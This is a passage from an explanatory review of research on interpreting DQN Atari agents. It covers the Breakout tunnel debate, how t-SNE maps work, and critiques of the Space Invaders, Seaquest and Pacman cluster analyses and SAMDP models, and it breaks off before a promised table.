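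In 2018, Marcus addressed the tunnel directly. He quoted the claim that the system "realizes" what to do and replied that "it doesn't really understand what a tunnel, or what a wall is". He argued that it had learned "specific contingencies for particular scenarios", and that crediting it with the concept of a wall was overattribution, a term animal psychologists use for explaining an animal's behaviour with a richer mental ability than the evidence requires.

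Marcus's evidence came mainly from tests by researchers at the company Vicarious, who found that an agent failed when they made small changes to Breakout, such as moving the paddle to a different height. The agent used A3C rather than DQN. A3C is a later Atari learning method that trains a policy and a value estimate together. Marcus treated it as a more efficient successor to DQN, so he counted its failures against DQN too. That inference is reasonable but uncertain, because two learning methods can arrive at different solutions to the same game. Failure with a raised paddle is also ambiguous, because the network might detect the gap in the wall correctly and still move the paddle to the wrong place for the ball.

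DeepMind answered Lake and colleagues in November 2017, shortly before Marcus's paper appeared, with *Building Machines that Learn and Think for Themselves* (Botvinick, Barrett and colleagues, 2017). Its 19 authors, among them Kumaran and Hassabis, agreed that humanlike intelligence depends on rich internal models. But Lake's approach allowed designers to build in detailed knowledge of a subject, whereas Botvinick and colleagues wanted agents to learn their own models with as little hand-engineering as possible. They did not discuss the tunnel or claim that DQN understood its games.

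They argued that designers can supply a good model of physics because physicists have worked one out, but nobody has a comparable model of human dialogue or Japanese cuisine. Even Frostbite draws on knowledge of igloos, cold water, polar bears and the way video games use lives and levels. They answered the complaint that neural networks need extensive pretraining by saying that a hand-built model depends on its designer's past experience, which is a kind of pretraining too.

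Botvinick and colleagues also defended model-free learning, noting its large role in human decisions and citing newer techniques that had reduced the data DQN and related agents needed. These techniques partly address the complaint about 924 hours of practice, but not the point about new goals, since an agent that learns Q-values faster still learns them for a single reward rule.

They wrote that a model is valuable because it supports adaptive behaviour, and that it should suit the range of tasks an agent is likely to meet. DQN was trained on one version of Breakout, with the paddle always at the same height. By this standard, it did not need to learn anything that would still work at a different height. Marcus could accept that explanation and still deny that the agent had a concept of a wall, because for him a concept has to work outside the conditions of training. Much of the disagreement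 is therefore about what counts as having a concept.

### A test for the tunnel

An experiment can answer the narrower question of whether DQN aims for a gap in the wall. *ToyBox* (2018), which introduced a modifiable version of Breakout, proposes giving an agent a board with a tunnel complete except for one brick, then measuring whether the agent can hit that brick within a given time. The experimenter can repeat this for every column, but should keep the ball, the paddle and the number of missing bricks the same so that only the position of the gap changes.

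If DQN's shots followed the gap, even to columns it had rarely opened in training, a fixed routine could not explain its tunnelling, and Marcus's "specific contingencies" would have to be broad enough to cover tunnels in new places. If the shots kept going to the same part of the wall, the tunnel in the video would look like the result of a fixed routine. The test would need several separately trained copies of DQN, since one might have learned a routine and another a more general skill.

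Accurate aim would still not show that DQN plans with a model of the game. A network could learn high Q-values for moves that send the ball towards any gap, without predicting what happens after the ball goes through. Changing the goal would distinguish planning from this kind of learning. An agent with a usable model of Breakout could be told to leave the left half of the wall standing and work out which shots to avoid. DQN has no input for such an instruction, and its Q-values would remain highest for the moves that had broken the most bricks in training.

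## The t-SNE map of Space Invaders, 2015

In the 2015 paper, Mnih and colleagues also studied the 512 hidden units that feed the output layer, which recordings of play and graphs of Q-values don't show directly. They recorded the units' activations during Space Invaders and used an algorithm called t-SNE to plot each game state as a dot on a two-dimensional map. They took the map as a sign that DQN had learned to group states by expected reward, even when the screens looked different. Based on a second map, which added states from a human's play, they claimed that the representations generalise beyond the agent's own games.

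### How t-SNE draws a map

The 512 activations for a game state are the coordinates of a point in 512-dimensional space, so states with similar activations lie close together. The t-SNE algorithm, which van der Maaten and Hinton (2008) introduced in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, is designed to arrange these points on a plane so that close neighbours stay close.

It starts by turning distances into probabilities. For each point *x*ᵢ, it centres a Gaussian (a bell curve) on the point and computes the probability that *x*ᵢ would pick another point *x*ⱼ as its neighbour, if the chance of being picked were proportional to the height of the curve at *x*ⱼ:

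*p*(*j*|*i*) = exp(−‖*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖*x*ᵢ − *x*ₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

The sum runs over every point *k* other than *i*, and σᵢ is the width of the curve. The user does not choose the widths directly. Instead, the user sets the perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours each point should have, and the algorithm finds the width that gives each point that number. The exact definition is

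perplexity = 2ᴴ, where *H* = −Σⱼ *p*(*j*|*i*) log₂ *p*(*j*|*i*)

Suppose a point has only three neighbors, at distances 1, 2 and 3. Widening the curve spreads the probability more evenly among them and raises the perplexity.

| Width of the curve | Distance 1 | Distance 2 | Distance 3 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 1 | 81% | 18% | 1% | 1.7 |
| σ = 2 | 49% | 33% | 18% | 2.8 |

The algorithm uses a narrow curve for points in crowded regions and a wide one for isolated points. It then combines the two conditional probabilities for each pair into one similarity, *p*ᵢⱼ = (*p*(*j*|*i*) + *p*(*i*|*j*)) / 2*n*, where *n* is the number of points.

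On the plane, t-SNE measures the similarity of two map points *y*ᵢ and *y*ⱼ with a different curve, the Student t-distribution that gives the method its "t":

*q*ᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖*y*ᵢ − *y*ⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + ‖*y*ₖ − *y*ₗ‖²)⁻¹

with the sum taken over all pairs of different points. This curve has heavier tails than a Gaussian, meaning it falls off more slowly with distance. Van der Maaten and Hinton chose it because a plane has too little room. In ten dimensions, eleven points can all be the same distance from one another, but on a plane only three can. Heavy tails let the map place moderately dissimilar points much further apart. To make two points 1% as similar as a pair in the same spot, a Gaussian of the form exp(−*d*²) needs a distance of about 2.1, and the t-distribution needs about 10.

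Finally, the algorithm starts with the map points in a small random cloud and moves them step by step to reduce the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly the *q* values match the *p* values:

*C* = Σ *p*ᵢⱼ log(*p*ᵢⱼ / *q*ᵢⱼ)

Each pair of points behaves as if joined by a spring, which pulls them together if they are less similar on the map than in the data and pushes them apart if they are more similar.

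### What the map preserves

The divergence penalizes separating close neighbours much more heavily than placing distant points together. If two close neighbours, with *p* = 0.01, end up far apart on the map, with *q* = 0.0001, the pair adds about 0.046 to the divergence. If the values are swapped, so that two distant points end up close together, the pair's own term is about −0.0005. This error still raises the divergence indirectly, because the *q* values add up to 1 and a larger *q* for this pair leaves less for the others. Van der Maaten and Hinton conclude that this kind of cost function focuses on keeping local structure. Two points that are close on the map are therefore probably neighbours in the data, but confirming this for a particular pair requires checking the original distance.

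The sizes of clusters and the distances between them are much less reliable. *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson, 2016) tested the algorithm on artificial data with known structure. When one cluster was ten times as spread out as another, the two looked about the same size on the map, because t-SNE adapts its measure of distance to the local density. Another test used three clusters of 50 points, with one pair five times as far apart as another. The map showed this difference at a perplexity of 50, but at lower perplexities the clusters looked equally far apart. With 200 points in each cluster, none of the perplexities tested showed the distances accurately.

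The algorithm can also produce clusters from noise. Wattenberg and colleagues drew 500 random points in 100 dimensions, and at a perplexity of 2 the map showed distinct clumps. They recommend comparing maps at several perplexities. Van der Maaten and Hinton had earlier described the results as fairly robust to perplexity, with typical values between 5 and 50. Repeated runs can differ because the final arrangement depends on the random start.

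### Two hours of Space Invaders

For the first map, Mnih and colleagues let DQN play Space Invaders for two hours of game time, or 108,000 decisions at 15 a second. They ran t-SNE on the last hidden layer's activations for each state DQN encountered, then coloured each point by the state value the network predicted. These values, which t-SNE did not use to place the points, run from dark blue for the lowest to dark red for the highest. They also printed screenshots for selected points.

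The paper does not state the perplexity or show a second run. *Learning low-dimensional state embeddings and metastable clusters from time series data* (2019) gives more detail about its map of a DQN agent, which covers 47,936 states from 130 stretches of play in the shooting game Demon Attack and uses a perplexity of 40.

Similar-looking screens tended to lie close together on the Space Invaders map, as Mnih and colleagues expected. Much of this follows from how they collected the data. The screen barely changes from one decision to the next, and three of the network's four input frames are repeated, each moved one place in the stack. At a perplexity of 30, the states within one second of a given state would be enough to supply its neighbours.

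The more interesting finding was that some screens that looked different, but promised similar rewards, also lay close together. The paper's examples differ in their orange bunkers. Mnih and colleagues explained that the bunkers "do not carry great significance near the end of a level", so the network gives these screens similar representations and similar values. (The bunkers are orange only to human viewers, since DQN's input is greyscale.)

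This explanation is plausible, because few invaders remain at that point and the next large source of reward is a new screen. But the screens may have other things in common, such as the number of invaders left or their height. One could test the explanation directly by erasing only the bunkers from a screen and measuring how much the activations change. If the explanation is right, the change should be large early in a level and small near the end. Mnih and colleagues did not report such a test.

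"Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning" also notes that the network predicts high values for both full and nearly cleared screens, with lower values in between. A full screen offers many targets, so rewards come quickly. A nearly cleared screen has few targets left, but clearing it brings a new set of invaders. Suppose a full screen is worth 10, and future rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.99 per decision. Four seconds, or 60 decisions, before the full screen appears, it is worth 0.99⁶⁰ × 10, or about 5.5. Twenty seconds before, it is worth only about 0.5. A half-cleared screen has a lower value because it has fewer easy targets than a full one and the next wave is too far away to add much.

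According to the caption, DQN assigns high values to the nearly cleared screens because it "has learned that completing a screen leads to a new screen full of ...". As with the Breakout tunnel, Q-learning can produce these values without predicting the next screen, because the network only has to detect that few invaders are left.

### Why neighbours have similar colours

The smooth patches of colour on the map are weaker evidence than they look, because DQN's output layer is linear. If *h*(*s*) is the list of 512 activations for state *s*, the Q-value of action *a* is

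*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *w*ₐ · *h*(*s*) + *b*ₐ

where *w*ₐ is a list of 512 weights and *b*ₐ is a constant. It follows that the state values of two states can differ only by a limited amount:

|*V*(*s*) − *V*(*s′*)| ≤ *W* × ‖*h*(*s*) − *h*(*s′*)‖

where *W* is the length of the longest weight vector *w*ₐ. If *W* is 2 and the two sets of activations are 0.1 apart, the predicted values differ by at most 0.2. Any map that keeps true neighbours together will therefore tend to have smooth colours.

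This holds for any weights, including random ones, so an untrained network's map, coloured by its own meaningless predictions, would tend to show smooth patches too. A more demanding test would colour each point by the discounted return the agent went on to collect. If neighbouring states led to similar returns, the grouping would reflect something about the game and not just the arithmetic of the last layer.

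Two states can have identical Q-values and very different activations, because Space Invaders has six actions and the Q-values therefore depend on at most six independent combinations of the 512 activations. The map appears to contain such cases, since full screens are at the top right and nearly cleared ones at the bottom left, although both have high predicted values. The distance between the two groups may not be meaningful, but if t-SNE has kept neighbours together, the groups have different representations, and the hidden layer must carry information beyond the state value.

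For the same reason, the linear output layer does not force screens with different bunkers to be close together. Their closeness could be evidence of what DQN learned, provided they are close in the original 512 dimensions and would not have been close without training.

### Raw pixels and untrained networks

Mnih and colleagues could have checked this last condition by also mapping the same states from the raw pixels and from an untrained copy of the network, but the paper includes neither map.

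The pixel map matters because t-SNE can find meaningful groups without any neural network. Van der Maaten and Hinton used principal component analysis, a standard linear method, to compress 6,000 images of handwritten digits from 784 pixel values each to 30 numbers, then applied t-SNE. The resulting map separated the ten digits almost perfectly. In Space Invaders, two late screens may look different to a person because only one has bunkers, but most of their pixels are the same black background, so a pixel map might also have placed them together.

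Even random weights preserve some of the structure of the input, so an untrained network is a useful comparison. *Analyzing the Hidden Activations of Deep Policy Networks* (2021) made this comparison for agents other than DQN, using PCA instead of t-SNE. One type of agent received full images and the other received latent codes, which are compressed descriptions of the images. With latent codes, the untrained network showed about as much structure as the trained one, but with full images it showed less. This is some evidence that DQN's map would look different without training, since DQN also takes images, but the paper made the comparison by eye and used different networks.

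A clear map may also have little to do with good play. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (2022) used t-SNE to compare the representations that several methods learned in a maze. Two methods performed poorly even though their maps clearly reproduced the maze's shape, while another performed well with a map that was hard to interpret.

*Policy Distillation* (2015) trained a single network to imitate DQN agents on ten Atari games and mapped its first and last hidden layers. The games formed separate groups in both. The paper notes that in the first layer this may simply be because the games look different. In the last layer, the states of each game were more spread out, which the paper attributes "probably" to the statistics of the outputs. That fits with DQN's Q-values being a linear function of its last hidden layer.

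*An Atari Model Zoo* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) describes the most useful resource for filling the gap, a library of trained agents covering 55 games and seven learning methods, including DQN. The library comes with software that plays back an agent's games and maps its hidden activations. To make the maps, the software reduces the activations to 50 dimensions with PCA, then runs t-SNE with a perplexity of 30.

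Such and colleagues published two of these maps for Seaquest, one from A2C, which learns a policy directly along with a value estimate, and one from Ape-X, a more powerful variant of DQN. They shaded the points by score. One cluster on the A2C map contained states in which the submarine's oxygen was running out, and one on the Ape-X map corresponded to the series of moves for surfacing and refilling the oxygen. These clusters match recognisable situations in the game, but the paper includes no pixel map or untrained map for comparison.

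The library makes those comparisons easier. It stores the raw frames, processed inputs and hidden activations from each agent's test games. For the methods that Such and colleagues trained themselves, it also includes the network before training. They imported DQN from an earlier release and had only the final networks, so a researcher would need to create an untrained DQN network, which requires only random weights.

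Such and colleagues also ran t-SNE on the Atari console's 1,024 bits of memory (RAM), which hold the true state of the game, rather than on a neural network's activations. They put games by several agents on one map. In Seaquest, A2C and an evolutionary method visited much the same region, while Ape-X visited another. In videos, the first two agents dived to the bottom and shot until their oxygen ran out, while Ape-X behaved in a more sophisticated way. So a map can separate styles of play just because the agents reach different states.

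### Adding a human player

For their second map, Mnih and colleagues combined two hours of DQN's play with 30 minutes of a human's. They passed all the states through the same DQN and ran t-SNE on the combined activations. On the map, the human's orange points and the agent's blue points formed similar structures and overlapping clusters.

"Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning" says the overlap between points from human and agent play suggests that DQN's representations "do indeed generalize to data generated from policies other than its own", and shows that the agent went through sequences of states similar to those in human play. But the second conclusion weakens the first. The network always gives the same activations for the same input, so if the human and the agent reached nearly identical screens, their points would overlap even if the network had learned nothing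 that carried over to new situations.

Both players also start from the same full screen and shoot at invaders that move in formation, so some overlap is inevitable. DQN's training included random moves and games by earlier, weaker versions of the agent, so it covered a wider range of states than the agent's final style of play. Some of the human's states may have resembled those in training.

A memory map like the one in *An Atari Model Zoo* could show how similar the human's and the agent's states were. The claim would be much stronger if DQN gave sensible representations to human states that were far from any the agent had reached.

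Sensible representations should also support accurate predictions, but Mnih and colleagues did not report how well the predicted values for states from human play matched later rewards. The human's returns would be an imperfect standard, because Q-values assume the agent's best play. If the person missed an easy shot, their return could fall below a correct prediction. A better test would be to restore the game to each state the human reached, let DQN take over and record the return it achieves.

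*Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) suggests a similar approach, defining generalisation by an agent's performance in three groups of states: those it reaches through its own play, those it could reach only by playing differently, and those that normal play cannot reach. The states from the human's Space Invaders play that were unfamiliar to the agent would belong to the second group. Overlap on a t-SNE map does not measure performance in any of the three groups.

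### Concepts on the map

Two months after the DQN paper appeared, Kaj_Sotala (2015) used the first map to illustrate a theory of concepts in the LessWrong forum post *What are concepts for, and how to deal with alien concepts*. In this theory, concepts are tools for obtaining rewards, so a learner should group situations that call for similar actions or lead to similar rewards. Kaj_Sotala argued that DQN had learned a "primitive concept space", in which the relations between game states depended on their value and on how easily the agent could move from one to another.

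The screens with different bunkers fit this account. The full and nearly cleared screens fit only part of it, because they have similar values but lie apart, even though clearing the last invaders leads straight to a full screen. The map also does not show whether the ease of moving between states shaped the representation, because successive states look alike and would lie close together on a pixel map too.

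One sceptical reader of the post asked whether DQN had concepts of a ship, a shield or a bullet, and whether it could adapt if the ship shot from top to bottom. Someone replied that the agent had an internal simulator, although DQN is model-free. Another commenter bet that researchers could relate the activations to the player's position, the height of the enemies and the aim of a shot. The map could not test this, because t-SNE shows which states have similar activations but not which features of the game make them similar. *Graying the black box* (2016) looked for such features by colouring maps of Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman with game variables, and later researchers trained probes to read the variables directly from the activations.

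## Reading whole policies from the maps, 2016 to 2017

Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind had coloured their t-SNE map of Space Invaders by predicted value and explained a handful of screenshots. In *Graying the black box*, Tom Zahavy, Nir Ben Zrihem and Shie Mannor of the Technion used t-SNE maps to try to work out how their agents played Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman from start to finish. They concluded that DQN splits a game into stages, learns a separate skill for each, and owes its success to this hierarchy. Two follow-up papers turned the maps into simple models of play and claimed that DQN had learned an internal model of its games.

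### Colouring a map by hand

The researchers trained a DQN on each game and let it play, with occasional random moves, until they had recorded 120,000 game states, a little over two hours of play at DeepMind's 15 decisions a second. They used principal component analysis to reduce each state's 512 activations to 50 numbers, then ran t-SNE on the results with a perplexity of 30.

Zahavy and colleagues wrote programs that extracted facts about the game from the emulator's frames to find out what neighbouring states had in common. For Breakout, these were the positions of the paddle and ball, the ball's direction, the number of missing bricks and whether the wall had a tunnel, approximated as at least one fully cleared column. For Seaquest, they included the submarine's position, the oxygen level and the numbers of enemies and divers. If colouring the map by oxygen gives distinct red and blue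 regions, states with similar oxygen levels tend to have similar activations. The user can also click any point to see its screenshot and a saliency map of the pixels that most affect the predicted value.

To follow play over time, the researchers drew arrows between successive states on a three-dimensional version of the map. They looked for groups of points that the agent entered and left at definite places, and interpreted these as options. In reinforcement learning, an option is a behaviour that lasts for many decisions and has a set of states in which it can start, a rule for choosing actions and a condition for stopping. DQN picks one action at a time and has no component that selects options, so the options on these maps are patterns that the researchers found in its play.

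Finding such patterns took a lot of judgement. A reviewer for ICML, the machine learning conference that published the paper, called the method "largely a manual process" and pointed out that related states could be spread over several clusters with unclear boundaries. On the Seaquest map, for instance, the researchers gave the same number to several separate groups of points. In their reply, they agreed that the analysis was manual and specific to each game, but defended the discovery of hierarchical structure as new.

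### The left-hand tunnel in Breakout

The Breakout agent first dug a tunnel on the left side of the wall, then kept the ball above the bricks for as long as it could. Three clusters cover the digging. The ball is heading for the tunnel in one, on the right of the screen in another, and bouncing back after hitting bricks in the tunnel in the third. The predicted value rises as the tunnel gets deeper and is highest when the tunnel opens. The agent then moves to other clusters, which differ in the ball's direction and whether the ball is above or below the bricks.

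A second group's agent also tunnelled, which makes it less likely that DeepMind's result was a fluke. The paper does not report how many of the recorded games included a tunnel.

*Graying the black box* reports that once the agent entered the digging clusters, it did not leave them until the tunnel was open, and that every path from there to the later clusters passed through a single small area of the map. Both patterns follow partly from the rules of Breakout. The digging clusters contain screens without a tunnel and most of the later ones contain screens with one, so the agent usually crosses over when the last brick in the column breaks. The agent could have abandoned the left column and started again elsewhere, so it is informative that it kept going, but a fixed habit of shooting to the left would explain this as well as a persistent aim would.

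Colouring the map by time showed that the agent got stuck when few bricks remained. It visited the same states over and over while the ball bounced along a fixed path without hitting any bricks. DQNViz later reported similar loops and used well-timed random moves to break them.

### Divers and oxygen in Seaquest

The Seaquest agent scored about 5,000 points, compared with about 100,000 for human experts. The map helps explain why. It is divided mainly by whether oxygen is high or low and whether a diver is on board. The agent never visited the bottom third of the screen and never collected more than two divers.

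In Seaquest, a submarine that surfaces with six divers earns points for each of them and a bonus for its remaining oxygen. With one to five divers, it gets new oxygen but no bonus, and with none, it loses a life. The agent never had six divers, so it never received the large reward. Collecting six might also take half a minute, and a reward that far in the future adds only about 1% of its size to a Q-value. Reward clipping reduces the bonus further. Shooting a shark, by contrast, earns +1 almost at once.

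The agent's behaviour near the surface depended on whether it had a diver. With a diver, it kept shooting until its oxygen was nearly gone, then surfaced and refilled. The researchers identified this as a refuelling option, which could start at different oxygen levels but always passed through the same cluster just before refuelling. The agent hadn't learned this option perfectly and sometimes surfaced with plenty of oxygen left. Without a diver, it rose close to the surface as its oxygen ran down and kept shooting there, but did not surface completely.

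Zahavy and colleagues wrote that the agent "did not understand the concept of collecting a diver" and sometimes treated divers as enemies. They based this on saliency maps of three screens. In the first, the diver's pixels affected the predicted value and the agent shot at the diver. In the second, both the diver and an enemy affected the value. In the third, the diver had no visible effect. Three screens are too few to show how often this happened, and an agent that fires most of the time will sometimes fire towards a diver without mistaking it for an enemy.

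The predicted values are better evidence. They changed with the oxygen level and the number of enemies, but did not rise when the agent had a diver on board or one nearby to collect. The only benefit this agent had ever gained from a diver was being allowed to surface. The network therefore distinguished states with a diver from those without and acted differently in them, but it had not learned that divers could lead to a large reward.

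### A regular route through Pacman

In the version of Pacman that the researchers used, the player eats small bricks in a maze while two ghosts chase it. A bonus brick in each corner is worth more points and briefly makes the ghosts vulnerable. The agent ate the four bonus bricks at very specific times and in a regular order: bottom left, top right, bottom right, then top left. When few bricks were left, it hid from the ghosts in the top-left corner.

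*Graying the black box* describes this as a policy based on location, similar to solving a maze. It could also be a route that the agent had almost memorized. The emulator is deterministic, so games differ only because of the agent's random moves. Testing whether the agent could adapt its route would require moving the ghosts or the bonus bricks.

Readers can misinterpret a map if they overlook how the agent was trained. A bonus box worth 100 points sometimes appears in the maze. States with a visible box formed their own cluster, but the network gave them low values. In an early draft, the researchers took this as a sign that the agent had not yet learned the right values. A reviewer then reminded them that DQN's rewards are clipped, so the box counts as +1 in training, the same as an ordinary brick. In the published version, they attribute the low values to reward clipping.

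### From clusters to a model of play

In *Visualizing Dynamics*, Ben Zrihem, Zahavy and Mannor (2016) replaced the manual reading with an algorithm and applied it to Breakout and Pacman. They called it a work in progress. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Discovers Internal Models*, Baram, Zahavy and Mannor (2016) added Seaquest and a set of numerical tests. They acknowledged that the original claim to have observed skills lacked quantitative evidence. The expanded 2017 version of *Graying the black box* includes the resulting model.

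The model is a Semi-Aggregated Markov Decision Process (SAMDP). An ordinary Markov decision process describes a game by its states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads to each next state, and the rewards. With 120,000 recorded states, that description is too large for a person to read. A SAMDP treats each cluster of states as a single state and each move from one cluster to another as a skill, however many decisions the move takes.

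To build one, Baram and colleagues described each game state by its two coordinates on the t-SNE map and the value that DQN predicted for it. They grouped the states with a version of *k*-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of *k* centres, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats. Their version also considers the states just before and after each one in the game, so consecutive states tend to join the same cluster. They then counted how often the agent moved from each cluster to every other, ignoring very brief visits and any move with a probability below 10%.

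The value of a cluster *c* follows from these counts:

*V*(*c*) = Σ *P*(*c*, *c′*) × [*R*(*c*, *c′*) + 0.99ᵏ × *V*(*c′*)]

Here *P*(*c*, *c′*) is the probability that the agent goes to cluster *c′* next, *R*(*c*, *c′*) is the discounted reward it collects on the way, and *k* is the number of decisions the move takes.

Suppose a small SAMDP for Breakout has only three clusters, with these invented numbers:

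| Cluster | What happens next | Decisions | Reward on the way | Resulting value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digging the tunnel | Ball gets above the wall | 100 | 4 | 9.3 |
| Ball above the wall | Ball comes back down | 40 | 8 | 14.3 |
| Ball below, tunnel open | Ball goes back up (80%) or the agent misses it (20%) | 30 | 1 | 9.5 |

A missed ball ends the calculation with a value of 0. The last column comes from solving the three equations together. For example, the value of the digging cluster is 4 + 0.99¹⁰⁰ × 14.3, or about 9.3. The table shows that states with the ball above the wall have the highest values, and that digging is valuable because it leads to them.

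The real models had between 15 and 25 clusters. Baram and colleagues chose this range because larger models were too cumbersome to analyse and smaller ones were too simple. The number of clusters therefore reflects what people can analyse, and need not match the number of skills in the network. In *Visualizing Dynamics*, one of 20 Breakout clusters had a single main exit, and its average screen clearly showed the agent digging on the left. Clusters with more exits had blurrier average screens, and Ben Zrihem and colleagues interpreted them as less well-defined skills.

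Under these definitions, every common move between clusters counts as a skill, so the method will find skills in any recording of play. Baram and colleagues admitted that the skills depended on how the algorithm formed its clusters, and that the model gave little information about how the agent acted within each cluster. The clustering also uses distances across the t-SNE map, which are reliable only between close neighbours.

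### Choosing a model and testing it

Baram and colleagues tried different numbers of clusters and different time windows for the clustering, then scored each model on four criteria.

| Criterion | What it measures | Better when |
|---|---|---|
| Value error | Difference between the SAMDP's values and DQN's average prediction in each cluster | Low |
| Inertia | How spread out the points in each cluster are | Low |
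| Entropy | How unpredictable the next cluster is | Low |
| Intensity factor | How often the agent stays in the same cluster | High |

A cluster that always leads to the same next cluster has an entropy of 0 bits. If it led to each of 20 clusters equally often, the entropy would be 4.3 bits. The criteria conflict because a long time window makes the moves between clusters simpler but spreads the clusters out more. Baram and colleagues ranked the models on each of the four criteria, then moved down all four lists one place at a time until some model had appeared on every list.

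They compared the chosen model with 10,000 others that assigned states to clusters at random. None of the random models did better on any criterion. This shows that not every division of the states would have done as well, but the test is very easy to pass. In a random model with 20 equal clusters, the agent would change cluster at about 95% of its decisions. Dividing each game into 20 equal stretches of time would give clusters that the agent stays in for a while and leaves in a predictable order, without using anything from the network. Raw pixels or an untrained network would make a more useful comparison, as with the Space Invaders map.

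The value test has a similar problem. The clustering used DQN's predicted values, and the test then compared the SAMDP's values with DQN's average prediction in each cluster. The researchers also used value error to help choose which SAMDP to evaluate. Some of the agreement therefore comes from the method, but not all of it, because the SAMDP's values are based on rewards that the agent actually collected. If DQN had predicted high values in a cluster that led to few rewards, the two values would have differed.

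Two further tests used the scores of individual games. In most clusters, the agent tended to score more in games where it made the move that the SAMDP rated highest. These moves also matched the moves in the best games more closely than those in the worst games. The 2017 version of *Graying the black box* built the model on one set of games and tested it on another, which makes the second result more convincing.

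In the most practical test, the "eject button", the researchers divided 100 recorded games into high-scoring and low-scoring groups and estimated the probabilities of moving between clusters for each group. They then followed 60 new games and stopped any game whose moves between clusters began to look more like those of the low-scoring group. The average score in Breakout was 293 for all games and 400 for the games they did not stop. The same averages were 5,641 and 6,780 in Seaquest, and 230 and 241 in Pacman.

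The average score rose because the test left out games that were going badly, not because any agent played better, though Baram and colleagues present this as an improvement in performance. Nobody took over the stopped games to see what score was still possible. The result does show that an agent's path through the clusters carries information about how a new game will end. A simple warning sign, such as an early lost life, might have worked just as well, but the papers do not compare the two.

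### Is the hierarchy in the network or in the game?

Bricks in Breakout do not return until the player clears the whole wall. Any representation that reflects what is on the screen will therefore put early, middle and late screens in different places, and the agent will pass through those places in order. The same is true of the bricks that Pacman eats. In Seaquest, oxygen falls steadily and refills only when the submarine surfaces, so a map will show a sequence that leads to the surface.

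A hierarchical player would choose a goal, such as opening the left column, and pursue it until it was finished. DQN cannot store a goal between decisions because it has no memory beyond the last four frames. It can still behave consistently, since a half-dug tunnel remains visible and can trigger the next shot. The maps show that the agent's behaviour has stages, which is a useful description, but they do not show that the network chooses between them.

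Ben Zrihem and colleagues also drew a stronger conclusion, that DQN learns a model of its games without being trained to do so. They drew on the internal model principle from control theory, which they summarise as "Every good key must be a model of the lock it opens". According to a mathematical version of the principle, a system that solves certain control problems must contain a part that can predict how its environment behaves. Ben Zrihem and colleagues identified DQN's model as a SAMDP, which approximates the game's true Markov decision process.

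But the researchers got the probabilities behind the SAMDP's predictions by counting what happened in recorded games, where the emulator, not the network, determined each next screen. DQN contributed the actions, the predicted values and the activations that placed states on the map. Someone could build the same kind of model from recordings of a human player, using pixels instead of activations. It would predict the game, but we would learn nothing from it about what the player knew. The papers also do not show that DQN and its games meet the conditions of the theorem. To support the claim, one would have to show that the activations contain information about what will happen next, beyond what is visible on the screen.

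The researchers' best evidence for their view is a separate, unusual cluster of Breakout states. These states follow an emulator bug that sometimes lets the ball pass through the wall before the tunnel is complete. The network gave them values as high as those of states with an open tunnel. Zahavy and colleagues wrote that this indicates a representation based on the game's dynamics and not only on the pixels. In a March 2016 blog summary of *Graying the black box*, "indicates" became "proves".

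The cluster is evidence against the explanation that the network responded only to a fully open column, because such a network should have given these states lower values. But the ball's position is also visible in the pixels, so a network that had learned to give high values whenever the ball was above the wall would rate these states highly, however the ball got there. It could do this without representing how balls and walls behave, and it may have learned the high values from earlier cases of the same bug during training. The cluster therefore supports the claim that DQN groups states by what matters for reward, but gives little support to the claim that DQN can predict the game.

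The separation by divers in Seaquest may be stronger evidence that training shaped the representation. Only a few pixels show whether the submarine has a diver, while enemies and the submarine itself change many more. Having a diver would barely affect a comparison of whole screens, but states with a diver formed their own regions on DQN's map. Training could produce these regions by making the network more sensitive to a small detail that determines whether surfacing is safe. An untrained network's map of the same states could confirm that training caused the separation.

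Later work on a related network gave less support to the idea of a rich internal model. *Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks* (2018) introduced i-DQN, a modified network that compares each state with a set of learned reference points before it computes Q-values. This makes it easier to see which states the network treats as similar. The paper concludes that i-DQN's convolutional features were "extremely shallow" and could easily overfit to the sequences of play seen in training. This shows that a network of this kind can play Atari games with quite superficial features, but the Technion agents had a different design and may have learned different features.

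### The score on the screen

Zahavy and colleagues also suspected that DQN used the score display. When a player clears the first wall in Breakout, an identical one appears, so the score is the main visible difference between the two screens. The best agents at the time scored about 450 points out of a possible 864. *Graying the black box* gives the maximum as 896, based on the same 448 points per wall as DeepMind's video caption, but by either count these agents had only just started on the second wall. The researchers suggested that the network relied so heavily on the score digits that it failed to recognise a familiar wall with an unfamiliar score above it.

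Their evidence was a set of saliency maps from different games, in which the score digits affected the predicted value. An early draft also included a jump on the Seaquest map when the score went from three digits to four. An ICML reviewer asked how they knew the score had caused the jump, since an object had disappeared from the screen at the same moment. The published version leaves this example out.

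Even if the digits affect the predicted value, they may not affect which action the agent chooses. The agent might also do badly on the second wall for other reasons. It has to clear the first wall to see the second, so it gets little practice there, and it may get stuck in a loop before it breaks the last few bricks. The researchers proposed training an agent without the score pixels but did not do so.

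In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) removed the score in experiments on a different kind of network, the reward model, which uses the screen to estimate the reward the agent has just received rather than future rewards. The reward models received the same stack of four small grey frames as DQN and learned from recordings of a skilled agent, labelled with the true rewards.

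When the researchers blurred parts of the screen, the Breakout model responded most to the ball and the Seaquest model to the score display. When they then removed the score, the Breakout model's estimates stayed the same, but the Seaquest model's became much noisier.

The difference comes from the timing of the score display. In Seaquest, the score changes in the same step as the reward, so the model only has to detect a change in the digits, without identifying them. In Breakout, the score updates one step after the reward, too late to help, so the model had to use something else. A ball close to the bricks and moving towards them is a good clue.

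This shortcut would be less useful to DQN, because a change in the score reveals a reward the agent has already received. The current score could still help it predict future rewards if it indicates how far the game has progressed. The reward-model result makes it plausible that a network trained on Atari screens will use the score when it is informative, but it does not show that DQN does.

Michaud and colleagues also trained agents to play with and without the score on the screen. These agents used PPO, which learns a policy directly instead of choosing the action with the highest Q-value. Some learned from the game's true rewards and others from the reward models' estimates. The table shows the points they scored after 10 million training steps.

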